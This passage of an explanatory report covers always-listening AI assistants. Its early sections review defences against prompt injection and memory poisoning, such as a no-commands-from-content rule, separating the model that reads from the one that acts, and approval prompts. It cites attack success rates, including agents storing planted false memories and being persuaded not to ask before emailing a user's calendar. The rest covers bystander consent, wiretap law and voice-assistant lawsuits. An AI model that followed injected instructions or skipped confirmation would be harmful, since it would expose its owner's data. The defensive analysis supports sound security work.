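| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89% | 41% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81% | 1% | 3% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The best of these defences work very well, but a maker couldn't rely on the same one for every model. Warnings did much worse in other tests. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a small model tried to follow malicious pop-ups in 97% to 98% of runs with written warnings and 99% without them, though it completed the attacker's task in only 35% to 38%. Warnings with examples reduced the success rate of Chen and colleagues' altered recordings by less than seven percentage points for most attack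 goals.

Makers can also train the model to follow the rule or add software that detects attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' email tests, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside material still stored the false memory 49% of the time, and a program that scanned incoming emails missed 92% of the malicious ones. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) likewise concludes that existing defences against prompt injection only partly protect against poisoned memories.

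Even an agent that followed the rule perfectly could accept a false claim, such as one about a software version, because the claim is data rather than a command. Scepticism helps a little. When Zhang and colleagues gave their OpenClaw agent a sceptical personality, false posts misled it in 17% of cases, compared with 50% to 61% for more trusting versions.

The rule makes an always-listening agent somewhat less useful, because people mention what they want done in passing. If a woman asks her husband to book the car in for a service, the agent could make a note or offer a reminder, but it could not make the booking, even though that might be useful. The restriction seems reasonable, since the same words could have come from the radio.

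### Separating the model that reads from the one that acts

A maker can keep hidden commands away from any model that can act on them, instead of relying on that model to resist them. One model reads the captured material but has no tools. It passes a short, fixed form to a second model, which has the tools but never sees the original material. For a calendar, the form might contain only a date, a time and a name from the owner's contacts, so it has no field that could carry a command hidden in a web page.

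Chronicle only partly separated reading from acting. A sandboxed session read the screen and a later session worked with the user's files, but the first session passed on free text, which can contain instructions. OpenClaw's background checks had even less separation, because they ran in the same session as the owner's conversations.

*MemoryDojo*, which tested five memory systems, offers some indirect evidence that a narrower channel helps. Mem0, which uses a model to extract facts from each session, stored the planted instruction in 61% of runs, while the other systems stored it in at least 98%. Graphiti stored the instruction but returned only short facts about how things were related, so it retrieved the instruction in 33% of later tasks, compared with 86% to 90% for the two most exposed systems. Neither system was meant as a defence, and tailoring the instruction raised Mem0's rate from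 61% to 77%.

Forms can still contain false entries, such as a wrong date or a fraudulent account number. They also leave out most of what makes a notetaker useful. A date and a name can't convey the gist of a difficult conversation, so an agent that writes summaries has to pass on free text at some point. Running two models also costs more than running one.

### Asking before outward steps

If the agent must ask before it sends a message, spends money or shares a file, an attacker also needs the owner's approval. Voxtral-Mini, one of the models Chen and colleagues tested, often asked for confirmation before sending an email. An attack that made models read the user's calendar and email its contents succeeded 59% of the time on Voxtral-Mini, compared with 83% and 95% on two others. Asking was the model's own behavior, and the attack could often persuade it not to ask. Ordinary software that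 held every outgoing message until the owner approved it would be harder to bypass.

Asking the user first protects only against outward steps, not against the agent storing a false memory or giving bad advice because of one. Zhang and colleagues tried having the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. For OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the success rate of the email attack fell from 75% to 2%, mostly because the agent now disclosed what it had done. It still stored the false memory in 68% of cases, so the user would have had to read the report, recognise the problem and delete the entry. In a background check, there is no such request unless the maker builds a report into every check.

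Asking for approval takes up the owner's attention. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (2025) warns that an always-active agent must filter what it offers or its user will tire of suggestions. An attacker can also exploit the habit of approving frequent requests by making the malicious step look routine. A useful question would therefore give the origin of the idea as well as the address: "Upload the report to this site? This comes from a web page you had open last Tuesday." To include the origin, the agent has to store the source with every memory, which means keeping a more detailed record of what its owner has seen and heard.

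## People nearby who never agreed

A log of what a device's owner has seen and heard is largely a record of other people. Bystanders are people whose speech or messages someone else's device captures, such as a friend across the table, a stranger at the next table, or someone who messages a person whose computer automatically takes screenshots.

By switching on the device and accepting the maker's terms, the owner can agree to what happens to their own words, but not to what happens to a barista's. Whittaker points out in *Watch what you say* (2026) that Apple has protected the wearer's data with some care but hasn't explained how anyone else can opt out. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Whittaker that technology companies increasingly present privacy as a personal responsibility, although it also depends on social contracts.

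The owner can reasonably answer that the barista chose to talk to him, and that anyone who talks to another person accepts that the listener may remember and repeat the conversation. That answer doesn't apply to two people at the next table, because they never chose him as a listener.

### The café test

Joseph Cox, a reporter for the technology site 404 Media, captured both kinds of conversation in the café test described earlier. The barista did not know the watch was listening, and its summary of their chat included how he got a copy of *Grand Theft Auto VI* for less than the usual price. The watch also recorded other customers' holiday plans and the home city of somebody's girlfriend's family. The family was presumably not near the café, so a stranger's notes can include people who were never within earshot.

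Apple says Siri Recap gives priority to the wearer's own conversations, but also that it summarises whichever conversation is most audible to the wearer, such as a lecture in an otherwise quiet room. These are usually the same conversation when the wearer is talking, but when the wearer is silent, the most audible speech comes from whoever nearby is speaking most clearly, which in Cox's case was probably the barista. The watch may therefore have worked much as Apple designed it to.

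Apple also pauses Siri Recap while the wearer listens to something through paired headphones or uses noise cancellation on AirPods. If Cox had been playing music through his headphones, the other customers' conversations would probably have stayed out of his notes, though the customers couldn't have known that. A stricter design would summarise a conversation only if the wearer spoke in it. It would miss lectures and require the watch to recognise its wearer's voice, but it would have left out nearly all the café conversations that Cox wasn't part of.

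The test comes from one reporter using a beta version, so it shows what the feature can do but not how often it does it. Apple doesn't offer Siri Recap to anyone under 18, but a child talking to a parent who wears the watch can still end up in a summary.

### Who has to agree

US federal law allows a person to record a conversation if one participant consents, and the person recording can be that participant. This rule, called one-party consent, doesn't protect someone who records in order to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). Around a dozen states, including California and New Hampshire, generally require everyone in the conversation to consent, which is called all-party consent. Some states have different rules for phone calls and in-person conversations.

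A wearer counts as the one consenting party only in conversations the wearer takes part in. Legal protection also depends on how much privacy the speakers could expect. Under the federal statute, as published on GovInfo, speech is a protected "oral communication" only if the speaker shows an expectation that nobody is intercepting it and the circumstances justify that expectation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Definitions—"Oral Communication"*, the expectation would normally be justified in a person's own home or office, but not in a jail cell or an open field. A café falls somewhere in between. California's law on in-person conversations likewise excludes those that the speakers could reasonably expect others to overhear.

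The table applies these rules to three conversations that Cox's watch reportedly summarised.

| Conversation | Is the wearer's consent enough? | Expectation of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer and the barista | In a one-party state, yes; in an all-party state, no | Weak at a shop counter |
| The barista and other customers | No, because the wearer took no part | Weak at a shop counter |
| The therapy session of the wearer's partner | No, because the wearer took no part | Strong |

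The difference between one-party and all-party states changes the answer only in the first row. The therapy session is the most serious case anywhere in the country, because nobody in it agreed and both people could reasonably expect it to be private. A wearer's best defence there would be that the capture was an accident, since federal law punishes only intentional interception. That defence would weaken once the wearer had seen one such summary and left the feature on.

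New Hampshire's interception statute is among the harshest. Wilfully intercepting speech without everyone's consent is a class B felony, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Interception and Disclosure of Telecommunication or Oral Communications Prohibited*. The offence is a misdemeanor if the person intercepting the speech took part in the conversation. Journalists may still record conversations in public where nobody can reasonably expect privacy, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *New Hampshire*.

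AppleInsider's *Apple Watch owners face a legal gray area when using Audio Intelligence* (2026) says wearers are responsible for complying with the law. Apple's support page asks them to consider the people around them where conversations might be private or sensitive, but it doesn't tell them to ask permission.

### A recording, an interception or neither

Lovejoy (2026, *New Apple Watch features may require new legal precedent for privacy*) thinks the courts will probably have to decide how the consent laws apply to a watch that keeps no audio.

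Deleting the sound may not help much, because many of these laws cover more than recording. Weinstein (2026), in *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio*, points out that all-party states usually forbid eavesdropping as well, which could include a watch that listens in and keeps nothing. The federal definition of "intercept" covers the "aural or other acquisition of the contents" of a communication through a device, and doesn't mention storage. Under the same statute, contents include any information about the substance or meaning of what somebody said. Apple's condensed text preserves the topics of a conversation, so it seems to carry the contents even though most of the exact words are gone.

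Wearers and makers can reasonably argue that nobody intercepts the conversation. The department's *Definition—"Intercept"* limits the word to acquiring a communication as it happens. Nobody can hear or read the sound while it is inside the sealed part of the chip, and the wearer learns what was said only when the summary arrives some minutes later. A court might accept this argument, but it could also decide that the wearer acquired the words during the conversation, using a device the wearer had switched on for that purpose, and only read them later. The second reading seems more likely, since otherwise anyone could avoid the law by waiting before listening to a tape.

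Hearing aids also process every voice in the room, but federal law exempts a hearing aid or similar device that corrects poor hearing "to not better than normal". Live Rewind could come close to this exemption when a wearer with hearing loss uses it to catch a missed sentence. Siri Recap is much further from it, since it gave Cox details he hadn't consciously heard with normal hearing.

### Whether the maker is listening too

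A participant in a conversation can't be an outside eavesdropper on it, so a maker sued under a wiretapping law usually argues that its software is just a tool that a participant chose to use. Most of the rulings on this come from California. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains the two tests that judges there have used. Under the extension test, the maker is a third party only if it used the data for its own purposes. Under the capability test, it is a third party if it could have done so, even if it didn't.

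In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned businesses for customer service sued Google over software that transcribed their calls and suggested replies to the staff. Google compared itself to the maker of a tape recorder. It also argued that its software had done the listening, and that software is not a "person" under the statute. The court answered that Google is legally a person and had acted through its technology. This is close to the philosophers' view that an organisation has access to whatever its software can access.

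The court chose the capability test in February 2025. One clause of California's section 631(a) already forbids using what an eavesdropper has learned, so the judge saw no reason to require use under the other clauses. Google's terms let it use the calls if its business customer gave permission. Google argued that its contracts forbade using them without that permission, but according to National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025), the court found that a contractual ban didn't remove Google's ability to use them. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether Google had broken the law.

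Other rulings have gone both ways. In August 2025, another California judge applied the capability test to a company whose voice assistant takes pizza orders by phone, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). A month earlier, in a website chat case, the federal appeals court for the western states found no liability where a vendor could have read the messages but nobody had proved that it did, according to Fisher Phillips' *Federal Appeals Court Hands Out Win in Website Chat Wiretap Case* (2025). The two results are compatible, since a court can use the maker's abilities to decide whether it is an outsider and still require evidence that it read or tried to read something before finding that it eavesdropped.

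A live transcription service may still meet that second requirement, because it has to read the words to transcribe them. In *Ambriz*, the court found it sufficient at that stage that Google allegedly transcribed the calls and identified callers' intentions in real time.

The capability test also has a practical weakness in federal court, where plaintiffs must show a concrete injury. *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, a law journal article, argues that the ability to misuse data can't count as one by itself. That is a good argument against a plaintiff who alleges nothing else, but it didn't stop a case against Otter.ai, whose notetaking assistant joins online meetings. In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee found that people had plausibly alleged an injury from having their private conversations recorded, transcribed and retained without their consent, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy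 claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026).

Otter argued that it worked at the direction of the account holder. The judge found it plausible that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper, because the complaint alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them for its own business, including to develop machine-learning models (Baird Holm, *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*, 2026). Because the plaintiffs alleged actual use, their case would probably have survived under either test.

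The judge in the class action against Otter.ai found that several of the people suing had failed to show a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) reports that calling a conversation "private" or "sensitive" wasn't enough without some detail of what it was about. Bystanders who want to sue over the exposure of a conversation may therefore have to describe it in a public court filing.

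A suit filed in July 2026 against another notetaker, Granola, is more like the café situation. The plaintiff had never used the product, but she alleges that another person's copy captured her online meetings (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, *The Wave Continues to Build*, 2026). Like Apple, Granola says that it saves no audio. The federal part of her claim may fail because the Granola user was a party to the meetings and consented to the recording, as Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) explains. Her lawyers rely on the exception for a criminal or tortious purpose, but the appeals court requires that purpose to go beyond the recording itself.

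Apple says it can't read the text on its servers and doesn't label speakers, which would put it in a stronger position than any of these companies. Fireflies, a rival notetaker, faces suits in Illinois over claims that it made voiceprints of people to tell them apart. If a court accepted Apple's account of its servers, Apple could argue that it isn't an eavesdropper even under the capability test, because a technical barrier, unlike a contract, removes the ability to use the data. A plaintiff might answer that Apple writes the software and could change it. Under the extension test, a maker would have little reason to build such a barrier, because a promise not to use the data would usually be enough. The main objection to the capability test is that it risks classifying ordinary storage services as eavesdroppers, since almost any company that hosts data could in theory exploit that data.

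All these cases concern phone calls, online meetings or websites, and section 631(a) deals with communications over a network. No court has yet ruled on a watch that listens to people in a café. In such a case, the wearer may be easier to hold liable than the company behind the watch.

### Reviews by states, and the EU

New Hampshire is the only state known to be examining the watch features. Its justice department told Cox, for *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch's Always Listening AI Features* (2026), that its Data Privacy Unit was "actively reviewing this matter" and had been in contact with Apple. The department said it took seriously technology that "may capture or retain audio" without people's knowledge or consent. It would not comment further and has not said that Apple or any wearer broke the law. Apple's deletion of the audio would address the concern about retaining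 it, but not the one about capturing it.

The Illinois attorney general's office invited consumers who may be affected to file complaints, and California's did not respond to Cox. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen, a consumer group, described the features to around 80 state lawmakers and staff at a meeting. Weinstein says California is already considering further legislation on wearable devices.

Apple gives no reason for holding Siri Recap and Live Rewind back from the EU at first.

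### Signals to people nearby

Live Rewind, the more limited feature, shows a full-screen animation and a microphone symbol in addition to playing a chime. Siri Recap can run all day but, as Rijo noted, gives people nearby no cue.

| Product | What other people can notice | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Live Rewind | Chime, animation and microphone symbol | They come after the words |
| Siri Recap | Nothing | |
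| Amazon Echo | The spoken wake word and a blue light | A misactivation has only the light |
| Bee | A green light | People have to know what it means |
| Meta's smart glasses | A recording light | Some owners disable it |
| Otter | An assistant that joins the meeting visibly | It can stay on after someone leaves |
| Granola | Nothing, unless the user turns on a chat message or watermark | Both are off by default |

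Apple could fairly say that a chime every few minutes would make Siri Recap unbearable for everyone in the room, including the people the chime was meant to protect. A small light would be less disruptive, but owners can remove it. TechRadar's *Thanks to Siri Recaps, your Apple Watch is always listening* describes owners of smart glasses drilling out the light to record people discreetly. Most owners won't drill into an expensive watch, so a light would still inform the people around them. It would do nothing about recorders built to go unnoticed, such as those Clifford Chance mentions in the form of tie clips and credit cards.

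Granola advertises on its website that "other people in the room won't know it's there", and the complaint against it quotes the line. Barnes & Thornburg thinks Granola therefore can't argue, as makers of visible notetakers can, that a participant who saw the assistant and stayed had some chance to object.

That argument is limited because knowing about a recording is different from agreeing to it. A manager can ask someone to turn off a notetaker in a meeting, but a barista who sees a recording light on a customer's wrist still has to serve the customer, and would have to challenge a stranger in front of a queue to object. Asking first would avoid this problem, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* calls disclosure and affirmative consent the safest course for notetakers. That can work in a meeting with a list of participants, but hardly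 in a café where people come and go every few minutes.

### Messages on someone else's screen

On a computer, the bystander is usually someone exchanging messages with the user. When Microsoft's Recall saves a picture of the screen, it also saves any messages shown there, including those from people who have never owned a Windows computer. The sender, who may be on another continent, gets no signal that this has happened.

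People who write messages have less legal protection against recording than people who speak. New Hampshire's supreme court has held that people who send emails and instant messages implicitly consent to a recording of them, according to the Reporters Committee. That makes sense for email, since senders know the recipient will have a copy. It is less convincing for a message the sender has set to disappear after an hour, because the sender has shown as clearly as the software allows that no copy should remain.

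In May 2025 Signal, an encrypted messaging service that offers disappearing messages, changed its Windows 11 app so that, by default, the operating system treats its window as protected content, as it does a film from a streaming service. Recall and other screenshot tools then capture a blank area instead of the conversation. Signal said Microsoft had left it no better option. The change also stops users from taking ordinary screenshots of the window, and some accessibility software may not work properly.

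Any user can turn the protection off, so a sender still depends on the recipient's settings. It also blocks only images. OpenAI's Computer History logs typing instead, so a reply such as "so sorry to hear about the diagnosis" could be logged even though the message it answers was not. People talking in a café near someone wearing a listening device have no such protection, and rely entirely on the wearer and the device's maker.

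### The argument from taking notes

Defenders of these devices point out that people have always been free to write down in a diary what others tell them, and that a friend with a good memory can repeat a conversation years later. Siri Recap's summaries are shorter and less exact than many diaries. If a barista has no grounds to object when a customer goes home and writes about him, it isn't obvious why he would if the customer's watch summarized their conversation.

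The devices also help people. *Apple is listening* (2026), a blog post mostly about consent, acknowledges that a live transcript is plainly assistive technology for a person who is hard of hearing. Others may need help remembering. A record can also protect someone who was wronged. In *Waninger v. Marathon*, a scientist was dismissed in an online meeting and later received a transcript from the notetaker Fireflies that continued after she had left the call. In it, one of the remaining participants hoped that her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". She is suing for sex discrimination, and might never have known of the remark without the transcript.

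One objection to always-listening agents is that they remove the effort that used to limit how much people wrote down. A diarist picks out a few conversations, and a barista could see a customer taking notes at the counter and stop talking. Em, a privacy technologist, told Whittaker that anyone can take notes of every conversation, but this technology makes it normal "at all time and in every context".

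Numbers change the picture as well. If a share p of people wear a device that takes notes, and n people are within earshot, the chance that at least one of them is wearing one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one person in a hundred wears such a device, the chance that at least one of ten people within earshot is wearing one is about 10%. If one in twenty wears one, the chance is 40%, and in a café with twenty people it is 64%. These rates are illustrative, but even a device that few people wear can make note-taking likely in a busy room, and a customer who wanted to avoid it would have to stay out of the room.

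Widespread use could also weaken legal protection. Federal and California rules protect speech that people can reasonably expect nobody to capture. As more people use note-taking watches in cafés, that expectation becomes harder to defend, so people who never agreed to the note-taking could lose protection because others bought a watch. The same could eventually happen in offices, where the expectation has so far been strong.

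The comparison with notes works best for a wearer's own conversations, when the wearer asks for a note at the time and the other person can tell. Live Rewind is fairly close to that, apart from the timing of its chime. An all-day summary of the wearer's own conversations is further away, though a visible signal would help. The comparison doesn't justify summarizing conversations at the next table, because a person who sat in a café all afternoon writing down what strangers said would be eavesdropping.

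## What regulators and courts have found about smart speakers

Agencies and courts have looked into whether the makers of smart speakers and phone assistants kept their promises, which people near the devices depend on. The evidence varies in strength. A company that settles a lawsuit agrees to pay and usually admits nothing, so a $95 million settlement is not a finding that anybody eavesdropped. An agency's complaint contains only its own side's allegations. A judge's ruling carries more weight, but US judges often assume disputed facts in the plaintiffs' favour when deciding whether a case can go on. The strongest evidence is what the companies have admitted.

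### The people who listened to the clips

In April 2019, reporters revealed that Amazon employed thousands of people, some through contractors, to listen to Alexa clips and correct the software's transcripts. In July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than a thousand Google Assistant clips from a reviewer and judged that 153 of them had begun without the wake word. Later that month, *The Guardian* published the account of a contractor whose job was to listen to Siri recordings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that such contractors heard private conversations and confidential dealings in some clips that Siri had recorded by mistake.

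Amazon, Google and Apple all acknowledged that people reviewed audio clips. Amazon described its sample as extremely small, Google put its share at about 0.2% of clips, and Apple put its at under 1% of a day's Siri activations. None published how many accidental recordings people heard.

Recordings from accidental activations help a manufacturer's engineers reduce these errors. Someone has to confirm that nobody called the device, but the people recorded did not know they were supplying examples. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, Apple argued in court that getting explicit consent for every accidental activation was impractical. That is true at the moment of activation, since a device that could detect the mistake would not have activated. Apple could still have asked customers in advance for permission to use their recordings, and it soon began to do so.

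Apple suspended its review programme and apologised for it in 2019 (Axios, 2025). It later resumed reviews only for customers who had opted in. Google also paused its reviews and then asked users to opt in. Amazon added an opt-out setting, which protects only customers who know it exists.

Apple's current rules, set out in *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, allow only its own employees to listen to audio. If a customer opts in, Apple may keep their recordings for up to two years, or longer if someone has reviewed them. It stores them under a random identifier that changes several times an hour. But reviewers may see the names of a customer's contacts if these help them judge Siri's answer, so a clip without an account name can still reveal who is in it. The opt-in also doesn't protect a guest whose remark wakes Siri by accident.

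### Children's recordings at Amazon

In May 2023 the US government sued Amazon over what it did with Alexa recordings after the device had answered. The suit relied partly on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which forbids companies to keep personal information about children under 13 longer than they reasonably need it. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that Amazon saved the sound and a transcript of each request and by default kept both indefinitely. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, with a name, birth date and gender. Amazon kept the recordings of thousands of children who no longer used their accounts.

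Amazon gave three reasons for keeping children's recordings indefinitely: responding to their requests, letting parents review old recordings, and improving Alexa's understanding of speech. The government replied that a request takes a few seconds to answer and that the other two purposes don't require a permanent archive. The third reason is the most serious, because children speak differently from adults, which makes their recordings valuable for training. But a company can always improve its product further, so this reason could justify keeping any recording forever.

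The complaint's more serious allegation was that, until mid-2019, when a customer deleted a recording, Amazon deleted the audio but kept the transcript and continued using it to improve its products. The play button and the text both disappeared from the customer's screen, which suggested that both files were gone. Amazon therefore allegedly still had the transcripts after parents deleted their children's recordings.

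Amazon had similar trouble with location data from the Alexa app. It learned in February 2018 that copies remained after customers had asked for the data to be deleted, and it wrongly believed that October that it had fixed the problem. It took further action in September 2019 but kept finding errors until early 2022. Between August 2018 and September 2019, 30,000 employees also had access to customers' voice recordings, and about half of them had no business reason for it.

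Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty, about 35 minutes of revenue at the annual figure given in the complaint. The other terms probably matter more. According to the FTC, Amazon may not use voice, location or children's data to create or improve any product after a customer has told it to delete that data. This ban removes the main reason for secretly keeping transcripts. Amazon also had to delete children's inactive accounts, notify users of the case, and set up a privacy programme for location data.

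Amazon denied breaking the law, and no court ruled on the allegations. But the investigation affected Amazon's practices long before the penalty. In September 2019, two months after the FTC's first formal demand for information, Amazon began letting customers have recordings deleted automatically after three or 18 months, though it kept indefinite storage as the default.

### Lopez v. Apple

Siri users sued Apple on 7 August 2019, less than two weeks after the contractor's account appeared. They alleged that Siri woke without anyone calling it, recorded private conversations, and passed some recordings to outsiders. Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?* reports that they also suspected a link between their conversations and the adverts they saw. Some saw adverts for Air Jordan trainers or the restaurant chain Olive Garden after mentioning them, and one saw an advert for a surgical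 treatment after discussing it with a doctor.

Such coincidences are weak evidence, because some of the millions of phone users will see a matching advert by chance. Apple told Axios that it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles or sold it to anyone. The recordings might at least have shown what Siri had captured, but Apple kept deleting them under its usual retention policy after the users sued.

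In June 2024, magistrate judge Sallie Kim penalised Apple for deleting Siri recordings. According to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Restricted on Siri Trial Defenses for Deleting Recordings* (2024), she rejected Apple's argument that the deleted material was irrelevant and barred it from relying on gaps that the deletions had caused in the plaintiffs' evidence. A later order in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* limited the penalty, so Apple could still use other evidence to argue that it did not share user data for advertising.

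Apple's regular deletion of data protects customers' privacy but also destroys evidence about how the company treated them. A company can both protect privacy and preserve evidence by suspending deletion only for the people who sue, although a proposed class action may cover almost every customer. The judge found that Apple failed to preserve evidence, but she did not find that it had eavesdropped.

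Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle the case before trial. It did not admit wrongdoing, and said it had already addressed the concerns about contractors in 2019. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers had estimated Apple's possible liability at trial at about $1.5 billion. The settlement was about 6% of that. Apple also had to confirm that it had deleted the Siri audio it collected before October 2019, and publish a web page explaining what customers agree to when they opt in to review.

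In *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), Judge Jeffrey White of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved Apple's $95 million Siri settlement in autumn 2025. He limited the class to people in the United States who had owned or bought a Siri device and whose private communications Apple had obtained through an unintended activation between September 2014 and December 2024. A guest recorded by someone else's HomePod could therefore claim nothing if they had never owned or bought a Siri device. An appeal ended in November 2025, and Claim Depot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement* gave 23 January 2026 as the approximate payment date. iDrop News' *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving* put payments at about $8.02 a device, for up to five devices, compared with the $20 a device customers had expected.

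### The Google Assistant settlement

The first suit against Google over Assistant recordings dates from July 2019. The plaintiffs alleged that Google Assistant recorded people who had neither spoken the wake word nor pressed a button, that Google used the recordings to improve its speech recognition, and that contractors received some of them. They also made a claim closer to secret listening, that the devices could activate to collect data for speech recognition or in response to sounds such as breaking glass or a smoke alarm (Rijo, 2026, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*). Google denied all the allegations, and the court never decided whether they were true.

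In December 2022 the court certified a class of people who had bought Google's own devices, allowing them to argue together that Google had broken its contract with them. It refused to certify a class of users whom the Assistant had recorded by mistake, or a class of users whose recordings had gone to human reviewers. The stronger legal claim was therefore that the product did not match its description, although the suit had begun over people's private conversations.

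The $68 million settlement pays both buyers and people whom the Assistant recorded, but unequally. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* explains that a buyer receives four points for each device, up to three devices, and a person whom the Assistant recorded by mistake receives one. Somebody who bought three speakers that never misheard anything therefore gets twelve times as many points as a child whose conversation went to Google. Unlike the Apple settlement, this one covers members of a user's household who don't own a device, but it still excludes visitors.

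Judge Beth Labson Freeman gave final approval to Google's settlement on 13 October 2026. About 1.49 million people had filed claims. Rijo expects buyers to receive roughly $18 to $56 each and people the Assistant recorded about $2 to $10. The lawyers get $22.7 million in fees. By mid-October the court had not entered the final judgment, which it must do before claimants can be paid.

### Garner v. Amazon

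Amazon's case has produced the most detailed ruling on misactivations because Amazon has not settled. The plaintiffs are people who registered an Alexa device and people who live with a device someone else registered. On 31 March 2026, Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington explained his reasoning in *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. At summary judgment, a judge reads the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour and asks whether a jury could reasonably side with them.

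Lasnik cited an estimate that an Alexa device decides whether to wake about 2.4 million times a month and is wrong about once in a million. That makes two or three misactivations a month, in line with the plaintiffs' evidence of one to three. The rate is far lower than in the experiments that played television to speakers for hours, as one would expect, since many speakers sit in quiet rooms. About one recording in a hundred began with a misactivation. The share was about 15% in VRT's clips from the Belgian reviewer, but those were not a random sample.

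The judge dismissed the claims under Washington's consumer protection law. Amazon had told customers when they registered a device that the device could wake by mistake, and since at least 2019 it had explained in its public FAQ that it kept the resulting recordings. It had called false wakes "exceedingly rare" internally but never told customers so. It had also disclosed since 2014 that its uploads began slightly before the wake word.

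Lasnik assumed for the sake of argument that Amazon had misled people about whether it deleted recordings and transcripts on request and, for some of the period, about how it kept, reviewed and used recordings of false wakes. The claims failed anyway. Undisputed evidence showed that nobody had reviewed the plaintiffs' accidental recordings, and none of the plaintiffs claimed to have tried to delete any. They also offered no evidence that they had read the disclosures, so a misleading disclosure could not have caused their loss.

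This reasoning is sound as a reading of the statute, which requires a plaintiff to show that the deception caused the injury. It also protects most companies, because their customers ignore their policies. The FTC did not have to show that any parent had read Amazon's terms, deleted a recording and suffered a loss. Amazon paid $25 million in the FTC case, partly for keeping transcripts after deletion requests, but paid nothing for the same practice in the other case.

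The wiretapping claims fared better. Lasnik had already ruled that an intentional request to Alexa is not an unlawful interception under federal law, because Amazon is a party to that conversation. A misactivation is different because the people talking did not intend to involve any technology. Amazon argued that its device was not "designed to record" conversations meant for somebody else. Lasnik rejected this because the device is designed to record speech, and under the Washington statute it did not matter that the recording was accidental. Amazon also argued that such clips were too short or garbled to count as conversations. He thought this had some merit, but that deciding it would require checking each recording.

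Two plaintiffs whose spouses had set up their devices got different results on consent. Michael McNealy of New Hampshire lost because he had bought the device with his wife and let her set it up, so her acceptance of Amazon's terms bound him too. Lorlie Tesoriero's husband had bought and set up theirs, and there was no proof that she had authorised him to agree on her behalf. Her claim survived, but only for recordings made before she sued in 2021. The judge held that she had implicitly consented to later recordings by continuing to live with the device when she knew about false wakes.

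It is hard to accept that people who did not choose the device consent to it by staying once they know it makes mistakes. Someone who learns of the kitchen speaker's mistakes can ask a spouse to unplug it, but a teenager or a lodger may have no say. If knowledge is enough for consent, a maker could also reduce its liability by publicising its errors more widely without reducing them. But if staying never counted as consent, almost every device in a shared home would be a legal risk, however openly its maker described it.

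The federal claims raise the larger question of whether Amazon's interceptions were intentional, which Lasnik left for trial. Amazon did not intend any particular false wake, but it sold the devices knowing that about 1% of their recordings would begin with one. A car maker likewise knows that some of its cars will crash and does not intend the crashes, but Amazon also set the threshold at which its devices woke, and it kept and used what they recorded by mistake. A jury could more easily find that Amazon intended to keep the recordings than that it intended the false wakes, although the statute makes the initial acquisition unlawful.

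In July 2025 the judge let registered users bring their consumer claims as a class. He refused to let unregistered users do the same because they couldn't work out how many times Alexa had recorded each of them, according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025). A log that doesn't identify voices protects people from profiling, but here it also kept unregistered users from suing as a class. After the March 2026 ruling, the class representatives' consumer claim was gone, but three individuals' wiretapping claims remained. Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* records that by May the users had asked the judge to revive the class claim and Amazon was opposing the request.

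Amazon has won more clearly on advertising. In 2024 a federal appeals court refused to revive a lawsuit over adverts based on people's use of Alexa, because Amazon had disclosed the practice in its privacy notice, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Prevails In Privacy Battle Over Alexa Ad Targeting*.

### The Paris inquiry

The only known criminal inquiry is in France, where the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights group, filed a complaint about Siri with the Paris prosecutor on 13 February 2025. LDH's *Violation massive de données personnelles sensibles par Siri, l'assistant vocal d'Apple* (2025) explains that a former employee of an Apple subcontractor had alerted the group. TechRadar's *Did Siri break the law?* lists the accusations as violation of privacy, unlawful processing of personal data and deceptive commercial practice. The complaint is formally against persons unknown,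 a common device in French procedure, according to Latombe's parliamentary question, *Plainte de la LDH auprès du parquet de Paris contre Apple*.

The French prosecutor's office confirmed in October 2025 that it had referred a complaint about Siri recordings to the national cybercrime office (Bloomberg's *Apple Faces Probe in France Over Voice Recordings Made by Siri* (2025)). Apple denies misusing Siri data, and the inquiry shows only that prosecutors thought the complaint worth examining. Thomas Le Bonniec, a former Apple contractor, wants investigators to establish how many recordings Apple has made since 2014 and where it keeps them, according to SC Media. Investigators with legal powers could obtain those numbers, which the American settlements did not reveal.

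### What happened after a false wake

The table separates what is established in each case from what is still an allegation or an open question.

| Matter | Established | Alleged or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Human review, 2019 | People at or working for all three companies listened to clips | How many of the clips were accidental |
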